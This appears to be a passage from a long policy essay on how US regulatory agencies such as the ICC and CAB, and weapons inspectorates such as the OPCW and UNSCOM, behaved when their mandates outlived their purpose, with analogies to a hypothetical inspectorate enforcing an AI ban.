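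Congress passed the Motor Carrier Act in 1935. The economist Thomas Gale Moore writes in *Trucking Deregulation* that the ICC lobbied for it, along with state regulators and especially the railways. *Issues in Regulating Interstate Motor Carriers*, a 1978 report by Congress's auditors, gives four reasons for the law, none of which is monopoly: the Depression, the railways' financial trouble, competition between truckers, and the states' inability to regulate interstate traffic.

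The Act let existing truckers stay in business but required new ones to get a certificate from the commission. Truckers opposed federal regulation until the mid-1930s. According to the Cato Institute, their main association changed its position after the Supreme Court struck down an earlier law that let them limit competition among themselves.

An AI enforcement body could face a similar choice if researchers invented a safer kind of AI that did much of the same work as the forbidden kind. The invention would be a good reason to relax the ban. But bringing the new kind under the licensing rules would give inspectors more work and protect companies with licences for older systems from a competitor.

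### Huntington's explanation

In *The Marasmus of the ICC* (marasmus is a medical term for gradual wasting away), the political scientist Samuel Huntington (1952) argued that an agency lasts only while its political supporters outweigh its opponents, so it must replace supporters who lose interest or power. Until the First World War, farmers and other railway customers supported the commission and the railways opposed it. By 1920 the commission had ended the worst abuses, so customers took less interest in it, and farmers were losing influence as more people moved to cities. The railways had meanwhile adapted to regulation, and the commission turned to them for support.

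One example of that support came in 1950, when President Harry Truman proposed similar plans to strengthen the chairmen of six regulatory commissions, including the ICC. Railway witnesses dominated the hearings, and the Senate rejected the ICC plan by 66 votes to 13. Huntington wrote that the plans for the other five commissions went through, but he noted in a footnote that the Senate also blocked the Federal Communications Commission plan that day. The railways' lobbying therefore may not fully explain the ICC vote.

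In return, Huntington argued, the commission let the railways charge more. He compared freight rates with wholesale prices, setting both at 100 in 1913. From 1924 to 1929 freight rates stayed at about 165, while wholesale prices were about 140. By 1932 wholesale prices had fallen more than 30 per cent from their 1929 level, but freight rates had risen slightly. In 1945 freight rates were still higher, at 174 compared with 152 for wholesale prices.

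Two facts weaken this comparison. The 1920 Act required the commission to give the railways a fair return, which was hard to do without high rates once their traffic had collapsed. The commission had also refused most of the increases that railways requested between 1911 and 1917, so rates in 1913 may have been unusually low.

The commission's treatment of the railways' competitors is better evidence of favouritism. Barge companies complained in the mid-1930s about how their rates compared with the railways', but the commission did not decide their case until 1948. It also sometimes let railways charge less than the full cost of carrying goods that might otherwise have gone by water.

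Huntington expected the commission's dependence on a declining industry to destroy it eventually. He proposed replacing it with separate rail, road and water commissions inside the Commerce Department. Huntington later pointed out in *The ICC Re-Examined* that his critic, Williams, objected to giving the Commerce Department this role but did not defend the ICC itself.

The ICC nevertheless lasted 43 more years, and by the 1970s another industry had reasons to defend it. In 1978 the large intercity trucking companies it regulated took in $26.8 billion, compared with $21.7 billion for the major railways. Many truckers' certificates were worth a lot of money because newcomers had trouble getting them.

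### Capture or self-interest

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator comes to serve the industry it regulates. Huntington described the Interstate Commerce Commission as captured, but he said it acted to ensure its own survival, since the railways gave it political protection in exchange for favourable decisions.

Capture and institutional self-interest can occur separately. Officials who don't care about their agency's future may still favour an industry because they hope for jobs in it or hear only its side. An agency can also grow without being captured, as the ICC did before the First World War, when its staff increased eightfold while it refused most of the railways' requests.

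To tell a captured regulator from a self-interested one, we need cases in which the industry and the agency want different things. If the industry wants less regulation, a captured regulator should give up its powers and a self-interested one should try to keep them. If the industry wants protection but doesn't care which agency provides it, only a self-interested regulator has a reason to resist a transfer of its powers to another agency. The events of the late 1970s are a better test than the 1935 trucking law, which cannot settle the question because the railways and the commission both wanted it.

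### The members who pressed for deregulation

Moore traces the push for more competition in trucking to commissioners whom Presidents Gerald Ford and Jimmy Carter appointed from 1976 onwards. In November 1978 the commission proposed to give more weight to competition, and less to protecting existing companies, when licensing truckers. It also began to require established companies to show how a newcomer would harm them. In the year to September 1979 it granted 96.7 per cent of applications at least in part, according to its annual report. Some of the commission's staff also favoured lighter regulation, and a staff task force recommended it for 12 parts of the trucking industry.

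Three more reformers joined the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1979: the economists Darius Gaskins and Marcus Alexis, and Thomas Trantum, a securities specialist. The commission formally adopted the policy of competition that October, according to its next report. Gaskins became chairman in January 1980. According to Reason's *Regulation Retread* (1981), the commission threatened to deregulate trucking completely if Congress did not act, and this led to the Motor Carrier Act of 1980, which made it much easier for new truckers to enter the business.

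Neither capture nor self-interest predicts this behaviour. The main trucking association and the Teamsters union opposed the 1980 Act, so the members were not serving the industry. They were also giving up powers at an agency whose budget had grown faster than inflation, from $27.7 million in 1970 to $76.7 million in 1980. But members served fixed seven-year terms, so they had less to lose than staff who expected to spend their whole careers there.

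Even under the reformers, the commission would not endorse a part of Carter's railway bill that removed most rate protection for "captive" customers, those with no real alternative to one railway. It also opposed losing its say over truck safety. Both positions preserved some of the commission's work, though the first also protected customers who still faced the problem it was created to address in 1887.

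Derthick and Quirk's *The Politics of Deregulation* (1985) examines why reform succeeded in several industries, including airlines. Most political scientists had expected regulators, regulated companies and members of Congress to block it together, since all three seemed to benefit from the existing rules. The ICC's record suggests that a president can weaken such an alliance by appointing people who disagree with it. The next president can reverse the change. Ronald Reagan chose the lawyer Reese Taylor to lead the commission, and *Reason* magazine complained in 1981 that Taylor was turning it back towards regulation.

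### Fifteen years with little to do

In October 1980, the Staggers Rail Act reduced the commission's control over railways as well. The railways' association and rail unions supported the law, so the commission could no longer rely on its oldest industry allies to defend its powers. Its staff and budget then shrank rapidly.

| Year | Staff | Budget |
|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 2,161 | $11.4 million |
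| 1963 | 2,413 | $23.5 million |
| 1970 | 1,802 | $27.7 million |
| 1980 | 2,116 | $76.7 million |
| 1995 | 428 | $39 million |

The highest staff count in Hogue's selected years is 2,430, in 1938, while Diederich (2015) puts the peak at 2,700. By either figure, the commission had lost more than four-fifths of its staff by 1995. The table's budgets are not adjusted for inflation, so the real fall after 1980 was steeper than the table shows.

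Senators had introduced a bill to abolish the commission as early as 1970, and Reagan called for its abolition in his budget for 1987. Neither effort made much progress. The commission's leaders opposed closure, as did the regulated industries, their employees and the chairmen of the congressional committees that supervised the commission.

Opponents of the commission eventually bypassed those committees by targeting its funding. In 1993 an amendment to eliminate that funding fell eleven votes short in the House, according to the Heritage Foundation's *How to Keep the Promise To Reinvent Government*. The House passed a similar amendment in 1994, and Congress settled on cutting the budget by about a third. The next year's spending law provided no funding for the commission after 31 December 1995.

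Industry representatives warned that ending the Commission's funding without repealing the laws would leave companies with legal duties and no agency to administer them. If a legislature stopped funding an AI inspectorate but left the ban in force, the result could be worse, because researchers would still need licences for large experiments and nobody could issue them.

The theory of institutional self-interest fits the commission's conduct in its last two years better than its conduct in the late 1970s. Its leaders opposed closure, but they were willing to give up a great deal of work. In February 1995 GAO, the congressional audit office, reported that the commission's own analysis had found it could save 182 staff years and $16 million a year, roughly two-fifths of its staff and budget. The Department of Transportation recommended deeper cuts and abolition, but it also had an interest,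 since it would take over some of the commission's work.

The commission's leaders may also have had good reasons for wanting an independent agency. Smaller railway customers and transport companies, which had no jobs at the commission to protect, feared that officials under a cabinet secretary would decide cases politically. Larger companies tended to want to end regulation altogether.

Bill Clinton signed the ICC Termination Act on 29 December 1995. A new Surface Transportation Board took over the main railway work, including disputes over rates, while trucking licences went to the Federal Highway Administration. The commission's remaining members moved to the board and served out their terms. The board had 135 posts in the 1998 budget, equal to about 6 per cent of the commission's staff in 1980. Congress initially placed the board inside the Department of Transportation, then made it fully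 independent in 2015 and increased its membership from three to five.

The board was still needed to protect customers who depended on a single railway. But most of the system that Congress had built around that protection had outlived its purpose, especially the control of trucking, which Congress did not substantially loosen for 45 years. Congress could have kept the protection against monopoly and dropped the rest much earlier.

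### The Board of Tea Experts

The US Board of Tea Experts survived for almost a century with hardly any staff or money. Congress created it in 1897 to keep bad tea out of the country. Each year its members tasted samples and recommended standards, and government tasters compared every imported lot with those standards. No other food had a similar panel, and by the 1990s importers could check quality themselves.

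Patricia Dewitt, who studied the law and its repeal, says that the programme cost less than $200,000 a year and that industry fees paid for most of it. But The Pharma Letter's *FDA reform but what about the tea tasters* cites Senator Harry Reid's estimate that taxpayers covered about two-thirds of the cost, including the salary of the chemist who ran the board.

Those fees helped the board keep meeting after Congress first voted to cut off its money in the early 1990s. Congress had raised the fee on importers in separate legislation, and the industry also began paying each outside expert's travel costs, daily expenses and $50 annual fee.

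Congress gave the board no operating money for 1996, but the tea law remained in force. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which was responsible for the programme, had to propose a way to carry out the law without the board (FDA, 1998). Congress then repealed the law in April 1996, and the FDA kept its general power to stop unsafe tea.

An AI inspectorate would be much too large and expensive to escape attention as the tea board did. But if licence fees paid for it, it too could survive a legislature's decision to stop funding it. To keep control of its funding, the legislature could require the inspectorate to hand over the fees and ask for a budget each year.

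## The Civil Aeronautics Board and its leaders' case for abolishing it

The Civil Aeronautics Board (CAB) regulated American airlines from 1938, much as the Interstate Commerce Commission regulated railways and trucks. In the late 1970s its leaders asked Congress to take away its main powers, and they later supported closing the agency, which happened at the end of 1984. An agency that sought a larger budget, as Niskanen described, or one captured by the industry it regulated would be expected to resist both changes.

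### Forty years of control

Congress created the Civil Aeronautics Board during the Depression. Its five members, appointed by the president, decided which airlines could fly between which cities and what they could charge. The law professor Michael Levine argues in *Revisionism Revised?* (1981) that legislators sincerely but mistakenly feared competition would ruin a young industry. The airlines wanted protection too. John Robson, who chaired the board from 1975 to 1977, recalled in the magazine *Regulation* (1998) that one executive had asked Congress in 1938 for relief from "destructive competition".

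In *Air Transportation Deregulation*, Elizabeth Bailey, a board member in the late 1970s, describes how the board restricted entry into airline markets. Between 1938 and 1976 it did not license a single new trunk carrier (an airline for the main long-distance routes), and in the early 1970s it refused even to consider applications for new routes. Continental Airlines waited eight years for permission to fly between San Diego and Denver, and got it only after a federal appeals court intervened.

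Robson wrote that the board often chose a winner because of politics or precedent and left its staff to find a plausible reason. According to an account from the Hoover Institution, superiors gave Michael Roach, a lawyer who joined the staff in 1967, the name of the airline that was to receive a route and told him to write the justification. He made one up, and the board did not change a word. Roach came to oppose the whole system and left in 1974.

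### Cheaper flights inside California and Texas

The board had no authority over airlines that flew only within one state, so researchers could compare regulated and unregulated flights. In 1965 Levine showed that fares within California were about half those on interstate routes of similar length. William Jordan confirmed the finding in 1970, and in the early 1970s Southwest Airlines began to make money from low fares within Texas.

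These studies had little political effect until Senator Edward Kennedy took up the subject. In 1974 he hired Stephen Breyer, a Harvard law professor and later a Supreme Court justice, to run the staff of a minor subcommittee. Breyer let him choose between airline regulation and procedural reforms arising from Watergate, and Kennedy chose airlines. He held a first hearing that autumn and the main hearings in 1975.

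Bailey describes how Breyer's staff tested the claim that fares were too high. In 1974 a passenger paid $18.75 to fly the 338 miles from San Francisco to Los Angeles on Pacific Southwest Airlines, which the board did not regulate. Flying the 399 miles from Boston to Washington on a regulated airline cost $41.67, nearly twice as much per mile. Both routes had similar numbers of passengers, and federal aviation officials found that eastern weather added nothing to costs. The airlines' own trade association could explain only about $6 of a gap that was $20 to $30 on most routes.

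Much of the difference came from empty seats. Pacific Southwest put 158 seats in a Boeing 727-200 and filled 60 per cent of them, or about 95 per flight. American Airlines put 121 seats in the same aircraft and filled 55 per cent, or about 67. The economists George Douglas and James Miller had explained in 1974 that airlines unable to compete on price competed by flying more often, and the cost of the extra flights used up their profits. The rules therefore raised fares without making the airlines rich.

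Under an effective worldwide ban on general AI, nobody could make this kind of comparison, because there would be no equivalent of California.

### From defending the rules to loosening them

At Kennedy's hearings the board defended the system, and according to the Hoover Institution the only other witnesses to do so came from the industry. But some of the board's staff already disagreed. In 1975 the board asked Roy Pulsifer, an assistant director in the bureau that handled operating rights, to lead a study of its own work. He chose three colleagues and Lucile Keyes, an economist who had criticised the limits on entry since 1949. That July they recommended ending controls on entry, exit and fares within three to five years, which would have removed most of the work of Pulsifer's own bureau.

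President Gerald Ford appointed Robson the same year. Robson later said that he had few views on airline policy then, but that the government had no money for new programmes and the airline question was already under discussion. In April 1976 he and his colleagues unanimously announced their support for deregulation.

Robson claimed in 1998 that this announcement triggered the board's abolition, but the board was not yet asking to be abolished. The Heritage Foundation's *Airline Deregulation* describes the bill the board sent to Congress that June as limited, and Levine calls its early efforts timid. But in the same month the board proposed removing nearly all economic controls on cargo flights, more than either Kennedy or the Ford administration had proposed.

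The economist Alfred Kahn, President Jimmy Carter's choice as chairman, arrived in the summer of 1977. He had written the leading treatise on the economics of regulation, but he had not decided in advance to deregulate airlines. He brought in as senior staff Levine and Darius Gaskins, who later led the reformers at the Interstate Commerce Commission. Roach also returned.

Kahn's team found ways to loosen the rules without waiting for Congress. Under the old procedure, a new airline had to prove that the public needed its service. The board now asked existing airlines to "show cause" why anyone should not be free to serve underused airports such as Newark, Baltimore and Chicago's Midway. It used the same method to allow discounts that would fill empty seats. The reformers started with changes that would help both passengers and airlines because they wanted early successes to show Congress.

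Cargo deregulation was another success. Congress removed most economic controls on cargo airlines in November 1977. Federal Express, which could previously use only small aircraft, bought larger jets. Its shipments grew by 38 per cent in 1978, compared with 15 per cent the year before. Cities that had lost cargo flights under regulation gained the most new ones. The chaos opponents had predicted did not occur, and Bailey thinks this made the passenger bill much easier to pass.

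### A law with an end date for each power

Carter signed the Airline Deregulation Act on 24 October 1978. The act set a date for ending or transferring each of the board's main powers.

| Power | Date the board would lose it | What the 1978 Act planned |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic routes | 31 December 1981 | Ends |
| Domestic fares | 1 January 1983 | Ends |
| Subsidy for flights to small communities | 1 January 1985 | Transportation Department |
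| International aviation | 1 January 1985 | Transportation Department, consulting the State Department |
| Approval of agreements between airlines | 1 January 1985 | Justice Department |
| Domestic airmail rates | 1 January 1985 | Postal Service |

In the meantime, the Act also stopped the board from rejecting a fare as too low unless the fare was predatory or more than 50 per cent below a standard level. Anyone who complained that a fare was too low had to prove it.

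The board had to report by January 1984 on how the changes were working and whether it thought the public interest required it to continue. Whatever the board concluded, it would close automatically a year later unless Congress passed a new law, so officials who wanted to keep it would have had to persuade both houses and the president. Congress set no such deadline for the Interstate Commerce Commission when it deregulated trucking and railways in 1980, and the commission lasted another fifteen years.

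### Where the staff and the tasks went

Kahn left the board just after Congress passed the bill. Carter wrote to the board that he would understand if the departure caused particular concern, because the bill provided for the board's eventual abolition. He immediately named Marvin Cohen, a sitting member, as the next chairman. Levine, who had worked with the career staff, says they were sceptical of deregulation at first but came to support it. He had helped to persuade them, so he may have overestimated his success.

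In October 1979 the board set up six task forces to plan its closure. GAO (1980), in *The Civil Aeronautics Board Should Expand Its Sunset Planning*, found that the task forces were concentrating on moving staff to other agencies. Even the one on consumer protection was identifying the staff who did that work and had not considered which rules another agency should take over. The staff were evidently thinking about their jobs, but by arranging transfers they had accepted that the board would close.

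In 1981, more than two years after Kahn left, the board and the Transportation Department each had a bill introduced that would have closed the board before 1985, according to GAO's *Legislation Needed To Clarify Future Of Consumer Protection And Federal Preemption* (1984). Neither bill passed. In 1984 the board told Congress it wanted the Transportation Department to take over its remaining consumer protection work. A regulator concerned with its own survival would have resisted both the early closure and the transfer.

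The board was less willing to question individual rules. After 1978 it continued to issue and revise consumer regulations, such as those on lost baggage and overbooked flights. From 1981 to 1983 it exempted one new airline from some of these rules, and complaints against that airline fell to about the industry average. GAO thought this might mean that competition could replace some rules. But the board had also closed its field offices, which would have reduced complaints as well. Neither the board nor the agencies that might succeed it had properly studied which rules were still necessary.

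By December 1984 the board had about 325 staff, down from 850 in 1978, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Airline deregulation is sending CAB, the US regulator, to the scrap heap*. The *Civil Aeronautics Board Sunset Act of 1984* transferred employees along with their tasks. It gave the Department of Transportation every power that Congress had not ended or assigned elsewhere, as well as the review of airline agreements originally meant for the Justice Department. In March 1985 the department was already publishing the count of passenger complaints, of which the board had received 10,332 in its last year.

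The subsidy for small communities continued after the board closed. Legislators had worried that airlines would abandon small towns once they could choose their own routes, so the 1978 Act guaranteed those towns a minimum level of service for ten years. Congress extended the programme in 1987 and made it permanent in 1996. The board's officials had gone by then, so they cannot have been responsible for either decision. The towns that received the flights and their representatives in Congress had their own reasons to defend the programme.

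### Why the leaders gave up their powers

The simplest explanation is that two presidents wanted reform and appointed people who would carry it out. Levine objects that theories of bureaucratic self-interest are supposed to hold regardless of who is in charge. He adds that Robson and Cohen were practising lawyers with no university posts to return to, much like the people who usually run such agencies. But a lawyer chosen by a president to pursue reform is not a typical regulator, even if his career is typical. Levine's argument works better for the staff, since no president chose Pulsifer or Roach, and both turned against the rules before Kahn arrived.

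The leaders' personal interests also differed from the board's. Levine concedes that Kahn and his chief aides had little to lose if the board became weaker. Kahn could return to his professorship at Cornell, and the economists whose respect he valued mostly thought airline regulation was a mistake. Robson described reform as personally rewarding because "you don't get a chance to change things very significantly very often". The CAB's leaders could improve their reputations more by dismantling the agency than by enlarging its budget, which is how Niskanen had expected officials to pursue reputation.

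The same motive could have the opposite effect under an AI ban. If the head of an inspectorate came from a research community that regarded general AI as extremely dangerous, he or she might lose the respect of close colleagues by recommending an end to the ban.

It was also hard for the board to retreat. Once passengers had cheap fares and cargo airlines had bought larger aircraft, reimposing the old limits would have hurt people who could complain. The appeals court's intervention in the San Diego case had shown that judges might not tolerate endless refusals. Yet opening routes was also legally risky, because the statute still required the board to judge whether the public needed each service. The reformers therefore had a practical reason to ask for a new law, which would protect their changes from lawsuits and from a future chairman.

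Derthick and Quirk give more weight to ideas. In a passage quoted by the Yale Journal on Regulation, they write that "elite opinion converged in support of reform". The historian Thomas McCraw made a similar point in *Prophets of Regulation* (1984), where he called Kahn's time at the board "the economist's hour". Economists had worked out the criticism and the remedy years earlier, so politicians had a proposal ready when inflation made high prices a public issue. *The Curious Origins of Airline Deregulation* looks further back, to the distrust of bureaucracy in the New Left and counterculture of the 1960s, which may help explain why a liberal such as Kennedy was receptive.

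Levine goes further and suggests that Congress and the board were simply trying to serve the public, and changed their minds when they saw better evidence. He argues that if organised interests decided such questions, the industry's unanimous opposition should have defeated reform. But the opposition was not unanimous, since United, the largest airline, endorsed deregulation in 1975 after complaining that the board had given it almost no new routes for eight years. The pilots' union, which stood to lose a great deal, had no full-time lobbyist. The economist Gary McDonnell concludes in *What caused airline deregulation* (2015) that economists' ideas and interest-group politics were both necessary.

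McDonnell's conclusion fits the sequence of events best. The California evidence had existed for ten years before the board changed its position, so it was not enough by itself. Presidential appointments and Kennedy's hearings drew attention to the evidence, and the split in the industry weakened resistance. Robson, Bailey and Levine all took part in the reform and described it as a success, so their accounts probably make the board's motives look more high-minded than they were.

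Later evidence suggests that their advice was sound. Bailey cites an estimate that in 2005 fares were about 30 per cent below what the board's formula would have produced, which saved passengers about $28 billion that year. But Robson reported that fares at airports dominated by one or two airlines were about 21 per cent higher than elsewhere, though still lower than under regulation.

### What testimony against interest is worth

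Testimony against interest is advice that would make the adviser lose budget, power or position if the sponsor followed it. Robson thought the board's support for deregulation carried unusual weight in Congress because people respected its expertise. The board also supported deregulation despite its stake in the old system, which was another reason to listen.

Suppose an agency enforcing a ban has a 95 per cent chance of advising its sponsor to keep the ban if it is needed, and a 70 per cent chance if it is not. Before hearing the advice, the sponsor thinks the two situations equally likely, so in 200 such cases it would expect the ban to be needed in 100.

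- The agency says "keep" in 95 + 70 = 165 cases. The ban is needed in 95 of them, or about 58 per cent.
- The agency says "lift" in 5 + 30 = 35 cases. The ban is needed in 5 of them, or about 14 per cent.

If the agency advises keeping the ban, the sponsor's estimate of the probability that the ban is needed rises only from 50 to 58 per cent, because the agency would probably have given that advice either way. If the agency advises lifting it, the estimate falls from 50 to 14 per cent, because an agency with a stake in the ban seldom gives that advice when the ban is needed.

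The calculation changes if the sponsor chose the adviser because he or she wanted to lift the ban. Suppose a new chairman would recommend lifting the ban 60 per cent of the time when it is needed and 95 per cent of the time when it is not. A recommendation to lift it then lowers the estimated probability that the ban is needed only to 60/155, or about 39 per cent. If the same chairman looked at the evidence and recommended keeping the ban, the estimate would rise to 40/45, or about 89 per cent.

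By this reasoning, Congress should have learned more from Pulsifer's 1975 study than from Kahn's testimony three years later. Pulsifer was a career official who recommended ending his own bureau's work while the board still defended the system. By 1978 everyone knew what the White House wanted, and staff who hoped for promotion under Kahn had a reason to agree with him. Kahn's support was still informative because he had joined the board without a firm view on airlines, but much of its value came from the evidence he presented.

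Airline deregulation would have been acceptable even with a 14 per cent chance that the rules were still needed, because Congress could have restored them. Ending a ban on superintelligence might be irreversible, so the sponsor would want more evidence. Suppose it also consulted a panel that had no stake in the outcome and was right nine times in ten. If the panel independently agreed that the ban could end, the estimated chance that the ban was still needed would fall from 14 per cent to about 2 per cent.

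## Weapons inspectors after disarmament: the OPCW and the UN commissions in Iraq

Congress set an end date for the Civil Aeronautics Board, but the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has none because it carries out a treaty of unlimited duration. Its inspectors watched states destroy their declared chemical weapons from 1997 until the last was destroyed in 2023, and the OPCW is still open. A UN commission that searched Iraq for banned weapons also stayed open after its main task ended, because the Security Council took four years to agree to close it.

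### What the OPCW was created to do

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since April 1997, forbids its members to make, keep or use chemical weapons. Members that have such weapons must declare them and destroy them while OPCW inspectors watch. Members must also declare chemical plants that someone could misuse, and inspectors visit some of these plants each year. A member that suspects another of cheating can demand a "challenge inspection" at short notice, but no member did so in the treaty's first 25 years.

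Eight states declared chemical weapons stockpiles, which WFUNA's *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025) puts at 72,304 tonnes in total. Russia and the United States held more than nine-tenths of that. The treaty gave the eight states ten years to destroy everything, but destruction took 26. The OPCW (2023) announced that the United States destroyed the last declared munition at a plant in Kentucky on 7 July 2023.

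That completed the OPCW's largest task but not its only one. In the treaty's preamble, the members resolve "to exclude completely the possibility of the use of chemical weapons". Inspectors can count destroyed shells, but they can never certify that no one could use chemical weapons.

### From destroying weapons to preventing their return

The OPCW's permanent staff, the Technical Secretariat, saw the end of chemical weapons destruction coming long in advance. In the OPCW's *Medium-Term Plan for the Period from 2015 to 2019* (2014), they wrote that the end point of the organisation's evolution was "not yet clear". They were more direct a year later, in a paper on the organisation's next decade (OPCW, 2015). "To stay relevant", they wrote, the organisation would have to move its focus from disarmament to preventing the re-emergence of chemical weapons, which would need new investment.

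The OPCW did roughly what they proposed. The *Medium-Term Plan of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons 2025–2028* (2025) repeats the 2015 vision almost word for word and adds that the OPCW is "the global authority on chemical weapons-related issues". The staff now follow developments in AI and synthetic biology, help governments write laws, and prepare for attacks by terrorists. In May 2023, two months before the last declared weapon was destroyed, the OPCW opened a new laboratory and training centre.

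Industry inspections did not grow to fill the gap. Before the pandemic, inspectors made 241 visits a year to chemical plants. The OPCW (2025) budgeted for 210 visits in 2026 and 241 in 2027, so the number will at best return to its old level.

The OPCW's budget was about €74.5 million in 2011, and members approved €82.9 million for 2026, of which €33.2 million is for verification. The total rose 11 per cent while prices in the euro area rose by about a third, so the organisation can buy less than it could when it was overseeing destruction at American and Russian sites. Most of this loss in purchasing power came before the destruction work ended. In 2021 the director-general, Fernando Arias, complained to members of a decade of lost purchasing power, and they passed the next budget by 102 votes to 12, according to The Trench's *OPCW*. Members then agreed to what the staff, in the OPCW's *Statement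 at the 56th Session of the Advisory Body* (2024), called "significant budgetary increases" for 2024 and 2025. These increases came just after the OPCW finished its main task, though they partly made up for inflation.

### Syria

Syria joined the convention in October 2013, and within a year the OPCW had verified the destruction of everything Syria had declared. But *Chemical Security Is National Security* (Koblentz, 2026) recounts that President Bashar al-Assad kept using chemical weapons. OPCW specialists asked about gaps in the Syrian declaration for eleven years and got little cooperation.

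At first the organisation's investigators could say whether someone had used a chemical weapon in Syria but not who. A joint UN–OPCW team had the job of naming those responsible until November 2017, when Russia vetoed its renewal in the Security Council. In June 2018 the OPCW's members voted 82 to 24 to give the task to the OPCW itself. The OPCW (2020) said this vote gave its new team a mandate. In its first report, released in April 2020, the team blamed the Syrian air force for three attacks in 2017. Its fifth report came out in January 2026, according to the index in CBW Events' *OPCW institutional documents*.

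Assad fell in December 2024, and Arias went to Damascus two months later. Global Issues' *Syria* (2025) quotes his hope of "closing the Syrian chemical weapons file for good". Inspectors visited a dozen sites in March and April 2025 with the new authorities' help, according to Global Issues' *UN hails new era of cooperation over Syria’s chemical weapons stockpile* (2025). The OPCW also set up an Office of Special Missions to run its work in Syria and coordinate emergency missions elsewhere.

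In May 2026 inspectors confirmed the find of dozens of weapons that Assad's government had never declared. In August they verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026). The find showed that the OPCW had good reason for its doubts about Syria and was not raising them to keep its staff busy.

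### Seven years and out

OPCW staff have less of a personal stake in their organisation's future than most officials, because most of them may serve for no more than seven years in total. The members adopted this limit in 1999, in a rule that makes the OPCW a "non-career organisation". The limit also brings in people with recent experience of laboratories and industry, and frees posts for more nationalities, a benefit the members mention in every decision on the subject.

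The OPCW (2003) set average turnover at one-seventh of the affected staff each year. If people arrive at a steady rate and all stay for the full term, the average staff member has three and a half years' experience. The limit also makes it hard to retain skills that the organisation seldom uses. Someone who joined in 2013 to help dispose of Syria's declared weapons would normally have left by 2020, five years before inspectors could work freely in the country. By the middle of 2030, hardly anyone at the OPCW will have seen a declared stockpile destroyed.

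The members have had to make exceptions to the limit almost from the start. They phased it in slowly to protect the organisation's effectiveness. Later the OPCW let some staff who verified destruction serve up to ten years, an exception that ended in April 2016. In November 2023 the OPCW (2023) acknowledged that the limit might be stopping staff from doing their job as well as they could, and let up to ten people at a time stay for up to three extra years. In March 2025 the OPCW (2025) allowed up to 20 posts to go to former staff, normally after a break of at least three years. Each can return only once, for another seven years, and the members will review the policy in 2027. The International Renewable Energy Agency, which also limits length of service, has complained of the same loss of knowledge in its *Report of the Director General Staff Tenure Policy*.

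Under the rule, even someone hired in the month the 2015 paper appeared would normally have had to leave by March 2022, sixteen months before the last declared weapon was destroyed. Most of the people who wrote that the OPCW must "stay relevant" were therefore not protecting their own jobs. They may still have wanted the institution to last, because they believed in its mission or because working there had led them to see it as permanent.

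A limit on service can also make inspectors loyal to their next employer. An inspector who will need a new job in three years, perhaps with their home government, has a reason not to offend potential employers. An AI inspectorate would face the equivalent risk if its staff expected their next job to be at an AI company.

### Survival or remaining work

The OPCW's new emphasis looks like goal succession, much like the American polio charity's turn to birth defects. The 2015 paper supports this reading, since it presents prevention as a way for the organisation to remain relevant. The new goal also has no end point. While the main task was destruction, members could subtract the tonnes destroyed from the tonnes declared to see how much work was left. The paper acknowledged that success in preventing re-emergence would be far harder to measure. A year without chemical attacks might show that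 inspections work or that nobody had planned an attack. Diplomat Affairs' *In the Post Destruction Era, a Continuous Need for the OPCW* even presents the "open-ended agenda" as a reason for the organisation to continue.

Clingendael, a Dutch research institute, asked in its 2017 report *Chemical Weapons Challenges Ahead* whether the OPCW could now manage with fewer people and less money.

The evidence that the work is real is stronger. Industry inspections and help for states under chemical attack were in the treaty from the beginning, so the staff did not invent them. Member states voted for the largest addition, naming those responsible for attacks. IDSA's *Preparing For The 4th Review Conference Of The Chemical Weapons Convention* suggests that the change of vocabulary towards prevention may also reflect what member states wanted. In 2016 member states set up their own working group on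 the organisation's priorities, which reported in OPCW's *Recommendations to the Fourth Special Session* (2018).

At least one OPCW member, India, wanted more inspections than the draft budget offered for 2026. It objected to the figure of 210 and argued that 241 would fit within the same spending limit. India repeated the point to the full membership in *Biennial Programme and Budget of the OPCW for 2026 and 2027* (2025). That a member had to push for more inspections suggests the agency was not trying to enlarge itself.

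The 2015 paper also contains a forecast that is hard to explain by self-interest. It assumed that no significant suspicions about undeclared stockpiles would emerge by 2025, and it projected lower spending on chemical weapons inspections. Officials who wanted to frighten their sponsors would have assumed the opposite. The forecast underestimated the danger, as the finds in Syria showed. A letter from arms-control experts, reprinted in *Time To Fund the OPCW* (Erath, 2026), also refers to almost 14,000 reported incidents of Russian forces using chemicals as weapons in Ukraine.

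The OPCW is mostly doing work that its members gave it, under a mission statement broad enough to outlast that work. But this is weak evidence about how inspectors would behave if the ban they enforce became unnecessary, because almost no government wants chemical weapons to be legal again. An AI inspectorate that lasted too long could also hold back AI, whereas the OPCW would waste about €80 million a year of its members' money and put chemical companies through some needless inspections.

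### Searching Iraq for weapons that might not exist

The Security Council created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) in April 1991, after the Gulf War. Under Resolution 687, Iraq had to give up its chemical and biological weapons and any missile with a range of more than 150 kilometres. UNSCOM had to find these weapons and oversee their destruction, while the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) dealt with the nuclear programme. The resolution also kept the ban on Iraqi oil exports in place until Iraq disarmed, so the inspectors' findings could be worth billions of dollars a year to Iraq.

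Governments lent UNSCOM most of its experts and usually kept paying them. Once the UN began supervising limited Iraqi oil sales in 1996, 0.8 per cent of the proceeds went to the inspections. Iraq therefore paid much of the cost, and the governments on the Security Council, which decided how long inspections would last, had little financial reason to end them.

UNSCOM supervised the destruction of more than 38,000 chemical munitions and 690 tonnes of chemical agent. It had trouble accounting for the weapons that Iraq said it had destroyed by itself in the summer of 1991, with no inspectors present and few records. Iraq also lied about its biological weapons, which it did not admit making until July 1995. It handed over a large hoard of documents only after Hussein Kamel, the son-in-law of Saddam Hussein who had run the weapons programmes, defected that August. After that, inspectors had good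 reason to treat a missing record as a possible sign of a hidden weapon.

Like auditors, the UN inspectors in Iraq estimated how many weapons the country had made or imported, subtracted those it had used and those they could confirm as destroyed, and called the remainder "unaccounted for". For example, Iraq had declared that it used 19,500 chemical bombs between 1983 and 1988, but an air force document that inspectors later obtained recorded only 13,000. The discrepancy could have been a clerical error, or it could have meant that 6,500 bombs, enough to hold about 1,000 tonnes of chemical agent, were missing.

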